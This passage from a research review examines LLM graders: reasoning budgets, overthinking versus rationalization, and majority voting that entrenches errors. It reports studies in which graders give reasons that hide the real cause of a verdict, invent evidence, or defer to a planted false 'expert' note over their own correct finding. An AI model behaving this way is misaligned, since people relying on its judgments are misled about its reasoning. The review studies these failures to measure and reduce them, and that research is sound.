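Omissions are hard to spot for a different reason. The grader has the whole consultation transcript, but nothing in the note shows that a fact is missing. Fox and colleagues made 131 damaged notes from 47 accurate ones, removing one fact each time. They measured how often the grader scored the damaged note below the intact one, counting a tie as half a correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Because the team made the omissions, they know which note is worse, so the test measures accuracy rather than agreement with people.

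They ran the same prompts with no reasoning and with high reasoning effort. The token limit rose too, from 1,024 to 12,000.

| Prompt | No reasoning | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions to check accuracy and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with a list of facts from the transcript | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Handwritten prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Prompt written by an automatic optimiser | 0.546 | 0.669 |

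The optimiser's prompt gained the most from a longer thinking budget. It tells the grader to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, which requires room to reason. The optimiser developed this prompt in trials that allowed no reasoning, so it found a good procedure that the grader could not follow in those trials. The handwritten prompt barely improved, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

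The difference matters more in practice than it appears to in the table, because a clinic has no intact copy of the note for comparison. On single notes, the model using the optimiser's prompt without reasoning detected 10.3% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 9.6% of intact notes. With reasoning and a majority vote over three runs, it detected 32.1% and falsely flagged 2.1%. The vote may account for some of the improvement.

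Changing the task helped more than thinking longer. Fox and colleagues built a system that first listed the facts from the transcript and then asked for a separate "present" or "absent" verdict on each. It reached 0.786 without any reasoning budget, well above the best result for a single overall score. Longer thinking also didn't help when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. In those cases, all four prompts stayed close to 0.5 at every budget.

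### Translations and summaries

Larionov and colleagues tested the effect of more thinking on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, comparing model scores with human ones. Higher reasoning effort brought the scores of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, closer to the human scores for English–German and Chinese–English translations. For Chinese–English, the correlation rose from 0.491 to 0.568. Higher effort made little difference for Hebrew–English translations and none for summaries.

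The prompts may explain part of this. For translations, the grader had to find each error and classify its severity, and more thinking can extend that search. For summaries, it rated qualities such as coherence and fluency, which depend more on an overall impression.

That explanation doesn't account for the DeepSeek results. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training to reason, and both models received the same prompts. R1's correlation with human marks was lower than V3's on English–German (0.364 against 0.490) and Chinese–English (0.441 against 0.512), and about the same on Hebrew–English. It was also lower on three of the four qualities of summaries, but higher on consistency, which is whether the summary's facts match the article (0.565 against 0.331).

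Consistency is the quality most like verification, so R1's advantage there fits the patterns that Zhang and colleagues describe. But o3-mini scored much lower on consistency than GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning OpenAI model, at about 0.24 against 0.43. Comparisons between separately trained models also mix the effect of thinking with every other difference in training. The results for o3-mini at different effort levels better isolate the effect of thinking, because the model stays the same.

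The length of a grader's reasoning on a particular text only weakly predicts how accurate its mark is. At high effort, o3-mini tended to write more when it gave a translation a lower mark (correlation −0.474), but the correlation between length and the size of its error was only −0.118. Larionov and colleagues take this weaker correlation as support for the idea that more thinking reduces error. However, it compares different translations, and those with more faults to list may also have been easier to mark accurately.

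## Is the grader overthinking, or defending a verdict it already holds?

A grader that does worse after reasoning may be overthinking, which means that further reasoning turns a right verdict into a wrong one. It may instead be rationalizing, which means that something else, such as the order of the answers or a label in the prompt, has already determined the verdict, and the grader produces reasoning that supports the verdict without mentioning that cause.

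A smaller thinking budget should help a grader that overthinks, but it would do little for one that rationalizes. In that case, the developer has to find and remove whatever decided the verdict in advance. If a grader overthinks, its verdict partway through the reasoning should be right more often than its final one, whereas a rationalizing grader's verdict should hardly change as the text supporting it grows.

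Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions, not from graders. The most striking result from the grader experiments fits neither explanation well.

### Second thoughts on hard questions

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 560 maths problems. It wrote more than 8,000 tokens on 312 of them. In 71% of these long outputs, the model used a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", and those outputs had 12% lower accuracy than the other long ones. They interpret this as evidence of overthinking.

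Hard questions could produce the same pattern without any overthinking. They take longer, give the model more chances to reconsider, and are more likely to end in a wrong answer whatever the model does. The long outputs did come mostly from harder questions.

Suppose that reconsidering never changes an answer. Half of the problems are hard, and the model gets 65% of them right. The other half are very hard, and it gets 40% right. If it reconsiders in 50% of its outputs on the hard problems and 90% on the very hard ones, 70% of all outputs contain a reconsideration. Those outputs are right 49% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. In this example, the difference in difficulty alone produces a gap of 12 percentage points, about the size of the one in the study.

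Zhou and colleagues avoided this mistake by running the same 60 competition problems at several token budgets, inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of less than one problem out of 60.

The team also counted how often answers changed from right to wrong, which would be the most direct evidence of overthinking. But the published counts can't be correct as described. Each count is the total number of changes between a starting budget and 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as the starting budget rises. Instead, the right-to-wrong count grows from 31 to 83.

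Individual cases are more convincing evidence that overthinking happens. Zhou and colleagues read 80 outputs in which a right answer had become wrong, and in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. On one counting problem, it reached the correct total of 220 within 4,000 tokens, then questioned whether it had overcounted and ended with 198. These cases can't show whether reconsidering does more harm than good, because the team selected only cases that ended badly. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cites research in which reflection mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely changed it.

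### The same question with more reasoning

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, provide stronger evidence that longer reasoning can do harm. They compared short and long reasoning on the same questions, both by asking for different reasoning budgets and by sampling five responses to each question and ranking them by length.

One task described an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were, with the answer always being two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little reasoning and 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. The models sometimes considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions, which is overthinking in the strict sense.

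A response may also be long because the model had already gone wrong and was trying to recover. Setting the reasoning budget in advance mostly removes this problem. Claude Opus 4 still got worse under that setup, but DeepSeek R1 did not show the same steep fall.

In another task, the models predicted 500 students' grades, on a scale of 0 to 10, from facts about their lives such as sleep, stress and hours of study. This sounds closer to grading, but the models never saw any student work. Of all the features, hours of study correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions gave study hours roughly the weight they deserved. As the reasoning budget grew, its predictions followed study hours less and sleep and stress more, and its error rose.

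When the team set the budget, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got steadily worse, but Qwen3-32B improved and several of the nine models showed no clear trend. When length varied naturally, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

Adding 8 or 16 other students with their real grades to the prompt largely corrected the fault and lowered every model's error. With these examples, Claude Opus 4 kept relying on study hours at every budget. In their reasoning, the models looked for the most similar students among the examples and predicted from those.

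A grader with vague instructions might drift in a similar way, from the strength of an essay's argument to its length or tone. That would match the earlier cases in which reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations. Marked examples might then help a grader that reasons at length more than one that gives a mark directly, though Gema and colleagues did not test this. They also had to design tasks to bring out the harm. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning.

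In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) drew on psychology to look for tasks where reasoning hurts language models. They tested models on six tasks, none of them grading, on which people perform worse when they deliberate. Models did much worse with reasoning on three of the tasks, and the effects on the other three were mixed. The largest loss, 36.3 percentage points, comes from comparing o1-preview, which reasons by default, with GPT-4o. The two models also differ in training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

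*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found signs that models both overthink and rationalize when asked what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers, and limiting thinking tokens helped. The models also took shortcuts, starting from one of the listed options and arguing backwards to justify it.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

In the best-known demonstration of rationalization, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions but gave other reasons for the choice in their explanations. A grader shown mostly "yes" examples could do the same, accepting a weak answer and then praising it. However, Turpin and colleagues tested question answering rather than grading, and they introduced the bias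 deliberately.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same behaviour on ordinary questions. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite yes-or-no answers, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

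When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In one of those, it noted that the two places are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

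The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o mini. Models trained to reason generally had lower shares than other models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share rose slightly when its budget went from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. It often declined to answer for lack of information with the small budget, but sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no with the large one.

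Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may simply change which facts a model recalls. In the median model, this could explain about half of the unfaithful pairs, in which the facts changed but the argument didn't. It can't explain another 18%, in which the argument changed but the facts didn't. The team also found traces of the bias in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began.

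*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that simple classifiers, known as probes, could predict a model's final answer from its activations before it started to reason. Pushing the activations towards the other answer made the model change its answer. The reasoning that followed sometimes contained false premises, and sometimes true premises that did not support the conclusion. This is good evidence that a model's answer can come before its reasons, though the experiments again tested question answering rather than grading.

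Comparing two answers in both orders is much like asking a pair of opposite questions. A grader with a strong position bias may find good reasons for preferring whichever answer comes first, and it is rationalizing if its reasoning never mentions the order.

### Doubt that ends in a stereotype

In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning behind biased answers. They used multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions give too little information to answer, so the correct option is "unknown". A model labelled 250,976 reasoning texts for behaviours such as making assumptions about a group or repeatedly second-guessing an answer. That model was a grader of sorts, but the biased answers came from other models that were answering the questions.

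Among the Qwen 3 models analysed in detail, only 0.72% of answers were both wrong and in line with the stereotype. Repeated second-guessing predicted these answers better than any other behaviour. Stated assumptions about a group were not a significant predictor overall, although they mattered more on questions with too little information. When second-guessing occurred with such assumptions or with outside knowledge about groups, up to 30% of answers were biased.

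The behaviour the team labels "overthinking" could also be rationalizing, because the label describes a finished text and does not record which answer came first. The model was overthinking if it started with "unknown" and reasoned its way to the stereotype, but rationalizing if it leaned towards the stereotype from the start and kept going until it had an argument for it. Either way, it would revisit the same options several times. The team checked that text length did not explain the result, but some questions may still make both doubt and error more likely.

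### Graders with a misleading label or note

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) used five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as graders to compare pairs of summaries. In most pairs, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model. They labeled each summary as written by either a language model or an older type of software, then swapped the labels. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the graders rewrote much of their explanations. About 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations used language that matched the false labels, compared with 10% or less for three of the other models.

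The standard prompt put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could only justify a verdict already given. The "structured chain-of-thought" prompt listed criteria to consider, but its published version also put the verdict first.

A third procedure made the graders first write notes with quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone. The team showed the graders false labels, then revealed the true ones. After the reveal, the graders changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the standard prompt, but only 5% to 22% when they wrote notes first. Reasoning before the verdict may therefore partly protect it from the labels. But graders using the notes called most pairs a tie, which is the right verdict for two paraphrases and also leaves fewer preferences for a label to reverse. The team did not compare any of these verdicts with human ones.

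In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger graders, which could run code and query databases to check whether another AI agent had completed a task. Software tests determined the correct verdict. The team had each grader judge a run three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a false note in the prompt saying that a "domain expert" had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

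The note overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The grader checked and found all 200 rows both with and without the note, but it passed the run without the note and failed it with the note.

Brown and colleagues used another model to compare each overturned verdict with the grader's original run. They describe three kinds of failure:

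- The grader investigated and reached the right conclusion in its own words, then deferred to the note. This accounted for 67% and 75% of the harmful changes in the two Claude graders.
- The grader made up evidence to support the new verdict.
- The grader stopped at the first sign that the note might be right.

Rationalization predicts made-up evidence, but deference is harder to classify. As in overthinking, the grader replaced a right conclusion with a wrong one, but it did so because of the note, not because it analyzed the task further. And when it openly cites the expert, it isn't hiding the cause of its verdict, as rationalization requires. Removing the note would help, but a smaller thinking budget probably would not, since the grader had already analyzed the task correctly. The result resembles the earlier anchoring experiment, in which a low prior score lowered GPT-4.1's marks whether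 or not the model reasoned first.

In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling the grader in a note that a fault was present had much more effect than asking it to check for the fault. A developer who has to pass on an earlier reviewer's concern can therefore reduce the risk by phrasing the concern as something to check.

The two Claude graders also changed more correct verdicts in runs where they investigated longer, while GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B changed fewer. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between long and short maths answers. Complicated tasks need more investigation and leave more room for doubt, so the extra investigation may not have made the Claude graders more suggestible.

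### Experiments that could separate the two

The table sets out four tests for a grader that performs worse with reasoning than without it.

| Test | If the grader overthinks | If the grader rationalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the verdict at several points in the reasoning | Agreement with people peaks before the end | The verdict hardly changes |
| Limit the thinking budget | Agreement improves | Agreement hardly changes |
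| Remove a suspected cause, such as a label | The verdict usually stays | The verdict often changes |
| Insert reasoning that favours the other verdict | The verdict usually changes | The verdict usually stays |

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran a simple version of the first test in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. They read five graders' verdicts on pairs of answers twice, at the first token and after the grader had finished writing. Among graders that opened with a verdict, later reasoning reversed it on 0% to 5.5% of pairs, so overthinking could have changed few of those graders' verdicts. However, a grader may be more likely to defend a verdict it has written down than one it is only leaning toward.

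In the experiment, the three Qwen 3 graders opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the team forced a choice at that point, the graders mostly picked whichever answer came first. Across all five graders, 89.7% of these forced choices changed when the two answers swapped places, compared with 47.5% of the verdicts they gave after writing. A researcher who treated the forced choice as an early verdict would conclude that reasoning had overturned it, even though the grader may not have had a verdict yet.

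The probabilities at the point where the grader states its verdict don't show when it decided, either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a grader that reasons first has usually settled the matter in its text by then. A better method would be to cut the reasoning off at several points, let the grader finish many times from each, and count how often it reaches each verdict. If 80% of the continuations from an early point end in the right verdict and only 40% of those from a later point do, the text in between made the grader less likely to reach the right verdict.

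Researchers can also examine graders' internal activations. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), activations recorded before the verdict predicted whether four graders would change their choice when the answers were swapped. This is consistent with position having already influenced the outcome, but the paper notes that it has not shown that the graders use this signal. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), probes often identified the preferred answer better than the graders' stated verdicts did. This doesn't prove that the graders reached the right verdict and then lost it, because the probes may combine information that the graders never combined.

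Laddha and colleagues come close to running the budget test. Their small graders accepted wrong answers after following the student's working, but the instructions changed along with the budget. Scores also spread less after a grader writes an explanation, but that doesn't settle the question, because it would happen whether the explanation changed the verdict or only defended it.

The most direct way to test whether a grader's reasoning affects its verdict is to replace only the text between the prompt and the verdict, keeping the question, the answer and the prompt the same. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), reasoning attached to an answer influenced graders that were supposed to judge only whether the answer was correct. That reasoning came with the answer being graded, so the result doesn't show whether the grader's own reasoning affects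 its verdict.

This test can also mislead, because language models tend to continue a text consistently. A grader may follow inserted reasoning even if its own reasoning usually makes no difference. The table also leaves out the possibility that a label biases the reasoning, which then determines the verdict. To check for this, a researcher could collect reasoning that a grader wrote with and without a false label, then insert each kind into prompts with and without the label. If the verdict follows the label whichever reasoning is inserted, the grader is only using the reasoning to defend its verdict. If the verdict follows the reasoning, the label does its harm by changing what the grader writes, and having the grader write its notes before it sees the label should help.

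## When does voting over repeated gradings entrench an error?

A grader can reach different verdicts on the same item when it reasons through it more than once, so developers often run it several times and keep the most common verdict. Majority voting removes mistakes that the grader makes on a minority of its runs. But if the grader gets an item wrong on most runs, voting makes the mistake more likely, because the correct verdicts are outvoted.

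### How votes add up on one item

Suppose a grader chooses between two verdicts, such as pass and fail, and each run on an item is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. With an odd number of votes $n$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $k$ correct votes, and the sum covers every $k$ that forms a majority. For three votes, the sum is $3p^2 - 2p^3$.

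To see what extra votes do, start with $2m-1$ votes and add two more. The result changes only if one verdict leads by a single vote and both new votes go the other way. Subtracting the chance of losing a right verdict from the chance of gaining one gives

$$P_{2m+1} - P_{2m-1} = \binom{2m-1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m\,(2p-1)$$

Let $p$ be the probability that a single run grades an item correctly. Each extra pair of votes raises accuracy on that item if $p$ is above one half and lowers it if $p$ is below one half. As votes accumulate, the share of correct votes approaches $p$, so the majority's accuracy approaches 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If a grader is right on 40% of its runs, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three votes and 15% of the time with 25.

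This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) relates it to a machine learning technique that combines many weak models into a strong one.

When there are more than two possible verdicts, the right one needs only to be more likely than each of the others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that a right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes scatter over many answers. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier". They prove that the chance of a wrong result shrinks exponentially with the number of votes if the right answer is the most likely, and that the chance of a right result shrinks in the same way if a wrong answer is the most likely.

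### Easy and hard items together

A real test contains items of both kinds. Suppose a grader is right with probability 0.9 on half the items and 0.4 on the other half.

| Votes | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.154 | 0.577 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

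Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the easy items and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones. Going from three to five raises accuracy by only 1.9 points on the easy items, because the grader already gets nearly all of them right, and lowers it by another 3.5 on the hard ones. A developer who tried only one and three votes would conclude that voting helps, and might then pay for 25 votes and get a less accurate grader than the one they started with.

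Overall accuracy isn't enough to predict this. Putting 0.65 into the formula as if it applied to every item predicts 72% accuracy with three votes and 94% with 25. The prediction fails because runs can be independent on each item and still tend to get the same items wrong. If one run gets an item wrong, the item is probably a hard one, so a second run gets it wrong 53% of the time instead of 35%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* also notes that with unlimited votes, accuracy equals the share of items on which the right verdict is the most likely one. That share is one half in this example.

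### Gains from a few votes

In published tests of graders, voting over a few gradings usually helps a little. *Rating Roulette* used three open-weight models to judge whether news summaries were consistent with their source articles. Each model judged every summary three times. The table compares the verdicts with human labels using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

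| Grader | Average single run | Vote of three | One run without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

For DeepSeek and Qwen, the vote was more accurate than the best of the three runs. The last column shows results with random sampling turned off, so that the model writes the same text every time. This also gives a steady verdict, but it did no better than an average run, so the vote's advantage came from combining different runs rather than from steadiness alone.

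If errors were spread evenly over the summaries, the formula predicts that three votes would have raised Llama to about 63%, DeepSeek to 78% and Qwen to 89%. The actual gains were well below this. Llama, which disagreed with itself most often, got about half of the predicted gain, and Qwen, which disagreed with itself least, got about an eighth. Most of Qwen's errors apparently recurred from run to run.

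*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) tested more votes on a different task, judging whether two transcripts mean the same thing. Voting over three gradings raised the grader's correlation with human scores from 0.8543 to 0.8628. Voting over five did worse than three overall, although it did best on one of the datasets. A mix of easy and hard items would produce this rise and fall, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

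Graders trained for repeated sampling gain more from it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving the marks used as rewards in training. For each question, the 27-billion-parameter model writes its own principles for judging the answers, then critiques the answers and marks each from 1 to 10. The team trained it with reinforcement learning to give the best answer the highest mark.

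Across four benchmark datasets, DeepSeek-GRM's average score was 67.9% with one sampled grading, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. An ordinary grader built on the same base model gained only 0.6 points from eight gradings. DeepSeek-GRM's score with 32 gradings rose to 72.8% when a second model, trained to predict which gradings were sound, kept only the half it rated higher.

The size of the gain from voting depends partly on which single grading it is compared with. When DeepSeek-GRM always chose its most likely next word instead of sampling, a single grading scored 69.9%. Voting over 32 gradings without the filter beat this, the best single-grading result, by 1.1 points. Most of that gain came from the RewardBench benchmark, where accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.5%. Accuracy on another benchmark did not change.

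The team also shuffled the answers before each grading. A grader that favours whichever answer comes first makes the same mistake on every run if the order stays fixed, so voting cannot correct it. Shuffling makes the favoured answer vary between runs, so the mistakes can cancel out. This suggests developers should vary anything irrelevant that might sway a grader, rather than repeat an identical prompt.

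### Backfiring votes in small models

None of these grading studies found that voting did much worse than a single run. The clearest cases of voting increasing errors come from small models answering questions rather than grading answers.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B answer 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with at least 64 attempts at each. A vote over 64 attempts was less accurate than a single attempt on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

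The two results are consistent because most of the questions that got worse already had low accuracy. If a model is right on 5% of its attempts at a question, voting can lower its accuracy by at most five percentage points, but it can raise accuracy far more on a question where the right answer narrowly leads. The count of harmed questions therefore exaggerates the damage, although a few questions got much worse, including one that lost 47 points. Llama's results are also weaker evidence than Qwen's, because its single-attempt accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

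Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested even smaller models, with half a billion and one billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems. They compared a vote over five sampled answers with a single answer produced without sampling. The vote replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, but it also corrected wrong answers, and it raised accuracy in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%, or six problems out of 200, a difference that chance could easily produce.

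The errors in that study also don't look like entrenchment. In 80% to 90% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. The models scattered their answers rather than repeating one mistake, so many of these errors may be noise from having only five votes.

These rates don't carry over to grading. A model solving a maths problem can make many different mistakes, so a right answer might win with 30% of the votes. A pass/fail grader can give only one wrong verdict, so its mistaken votes all agree, and it needs to be right more than half the time. On the other hand, a solver may have almost no chance of getting a hard problem right, whereas a pass/fail grader has an even chance just by guessing. The grader will do worse than that on an item only if something biases it towards the wrong verdict, such as a misleading label or an elegant argument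 with a hidden error.

### Averaging marks instead of voting

When a grader gives numerical scores, a developer can average the repeated scores for each answer instead of keeping the most common one. DeepSeek calls its method voting, but the method adds up the scores, which ranks the answers in the same order as averaging.

Averaging repeated grades, like taking the mean of a score distribution, can preserve a slight preference that voting discards. In the earlier example, a grader gave answer A a 5 with probability 0.45 and answer B a 5 with probability 0.2, and otherwise gave a 4. The table shows the chance of ranking A first, counting a tie as half.

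| Marks per answer | Most common mark | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 1 |

With enough runs, the most common mark is certain to be 4 for both answers, so voting produces a tie. Averaging the marks puts A ahead. Voting over five runs does better than voting over 25 because, with only five, A's most common mark is occasionally 5 by chance.

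A model's probabilities for each possible mark contain more of this information than the sampled marks do. In the DeepSeek experiments, the ordinary grader gained 1.1 points from eight gradings with votes weighted by token probabilities, and 0.6 points with plain majority voting.

Averaging fails when the grader's average mark is higher for the worse answer. More runs then make the wrong ranking more certain, as they do with voting.

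### The errors that remain

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a grader's error repeated grading can remove. Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each wrote 128 solutions to every problem in three sets, which covered competition maths, programming and logic puzzles. Each model then marked its own solutions repeatedly, and the team selected the solution with the highest average mark.

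Their measure, ranking error, takes every pair of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. It is the share of pairs in which the wrong solution's average mark is at least as high as the right one's. If $q$ is the probability that the model misranks a particular pair, the expected error on that pair splits into two parts:

$$q = q^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first part is squared bias and the second is variance. A pair the model always misranks has $q = 1$, so all of its error is bias. A pair it misranks half the time has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25.

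In the example with easy and hard items, the overall error of 0.35 with one vote splits in the same way into 0.185 squared bias and 0.165 variance. With 25 votes, the verdicts were much steadier but less accurate, because variance fell to 0.065 while squared bias rose to 0.358.

Buvanesh and colleagues found a milder pattern, in which variance kept falling as the models marked each solution more times, while squared bias fell at first and then levelled off. Between 10 and 20 rounds of marking, variance fell by 19% to 28% and squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. The team extended the trend in variance and estimates that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the error as compute grows.

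Repeated grading reduces bias when the correct solution has the higher expected mark. With few marks, random variation sometimes still puts the wrong solution first. Averaging more marks makes this rarer, which reduces $q$ and therefore $q^2$. If the wrong solution has the higher expected mark, averaging pushes $q$ towards 1 instead. The plateau in bias comes from these pairs.

The estimate of 91% to 99% partly follows from the definitions. With enough runs, each solution's average mark settles at a fixed value, so the model ranks almost every pair always right or always wrong, and nearly all remaining error counts as bias. The level at which the error plateaus is more informative about the model. After 20 rounds, Qwen3.5-4B still misranked about 23% of pairs on the programming problems, with a squared bias of 0.18.

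These errors limited the models' ability to pick out their own best solutions. The accuracy of the selected solutions levelled off, on average, 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems with at least one right solution among the 128. That share is a demanding target, because a single lucky solution is enough for a problem to count. In a smaller test on computer tasks, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts, and its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt.

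On one maths problem, marking solutions in groups exposed an error that repeated marking of a single solution had missed. The method, SCORPIO, puts solutions into random groups of four, marks each group in one response, and repeats this with new groups. GPT-OSS-20B had written 67 solutions to the problem that made the same mistake and 45 that were right, so a vote among the solutions would also have failed. When the model marked one of the wrong solutions on its own 20 times, it scored it 10 out of 10 on 19 occasions. When it marked that solution 20 times in random groups, it scored it 1 or 2 on 17 occasions. The mistake was assuming that three positive numbers were all greater than 1, and the model identified it when another solution in the group reached a different answer.

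Larger groups were not always better, since groups of eight raised the bias on programming problems. The plateau remained even with groups of four, and the 14.3-point gap comes from that method.

A different grader also reduced the bias. When GPT-OSS-20B marked Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, ranking error after 20 rounds fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on maths and from 0.23 to 0.13 on programming. GPT-OSS-20B is also more capable, so this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from simply using a different model. Gemma 4 E4B is a more informative comparison, because its bias on the programming problems was about the same as Qwen's. The two still disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and Gemma was right on slightly more than half of those.

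The study measures correctness, which test cases or a known answer can establish, rather than agreement with people. In its main experiments, the models also grade their own solutions. A model that makes a false assumption when solving a problem may make it again when grading, so the bias could be smaller when a model grades someone else's work. For essays and other open-ended answers, the plateau could be higher or lower, since the errors would include every consistent difference between the model's preferences and the human judges'.

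### Graders that share errors

A panel of different models should help if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. One hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common human label was treated as correct. Kohli also used answer pairs from RewardBench.

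To measure how far the models shared errors, Kohli calculated the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their mistakes and converted it into a number of effective votes. For $k$ graders,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Nine graders provide nine effective votes if they are uncorrelated and one if they are perfectly correlated. On MNLI, the correlation was 0.391, so the nine graders provided 2.18 effective votes.

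| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single model | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat the best single model only on MNLI, and only by 0.2 points. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy made almost no difference. On MNLI, asking the models to reason first raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

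However, a developer can identify the best model only by checking it against human labels. The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a model picked at random would be on average. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a vote across models agreed with individual human coders more closely than the average single model did, by 0.07 on a chance-corrected scale. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a vote of eight untrained graders matched human preferences on 47.9% and 50.4% of comparisons in two versions of a test, while one small model trained on human preferences reached 50.5% and 55.8%. As with the juries of small models described earlier, a panel protects against choosing a poor grader, but a good grader can still beat it.

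Some of Kohli's shared errors may not be errors. The items came in equal parts from those with low, medium and high disagreement among people, and at least 80% of people chose the same label on only 17.9% of the MNLI items. If people are split 45 to 40 and all nine models choose the less popular label, their choice is arguably reasonable. But even on the clearer items, the nine models provided only 2.67 effective votes.

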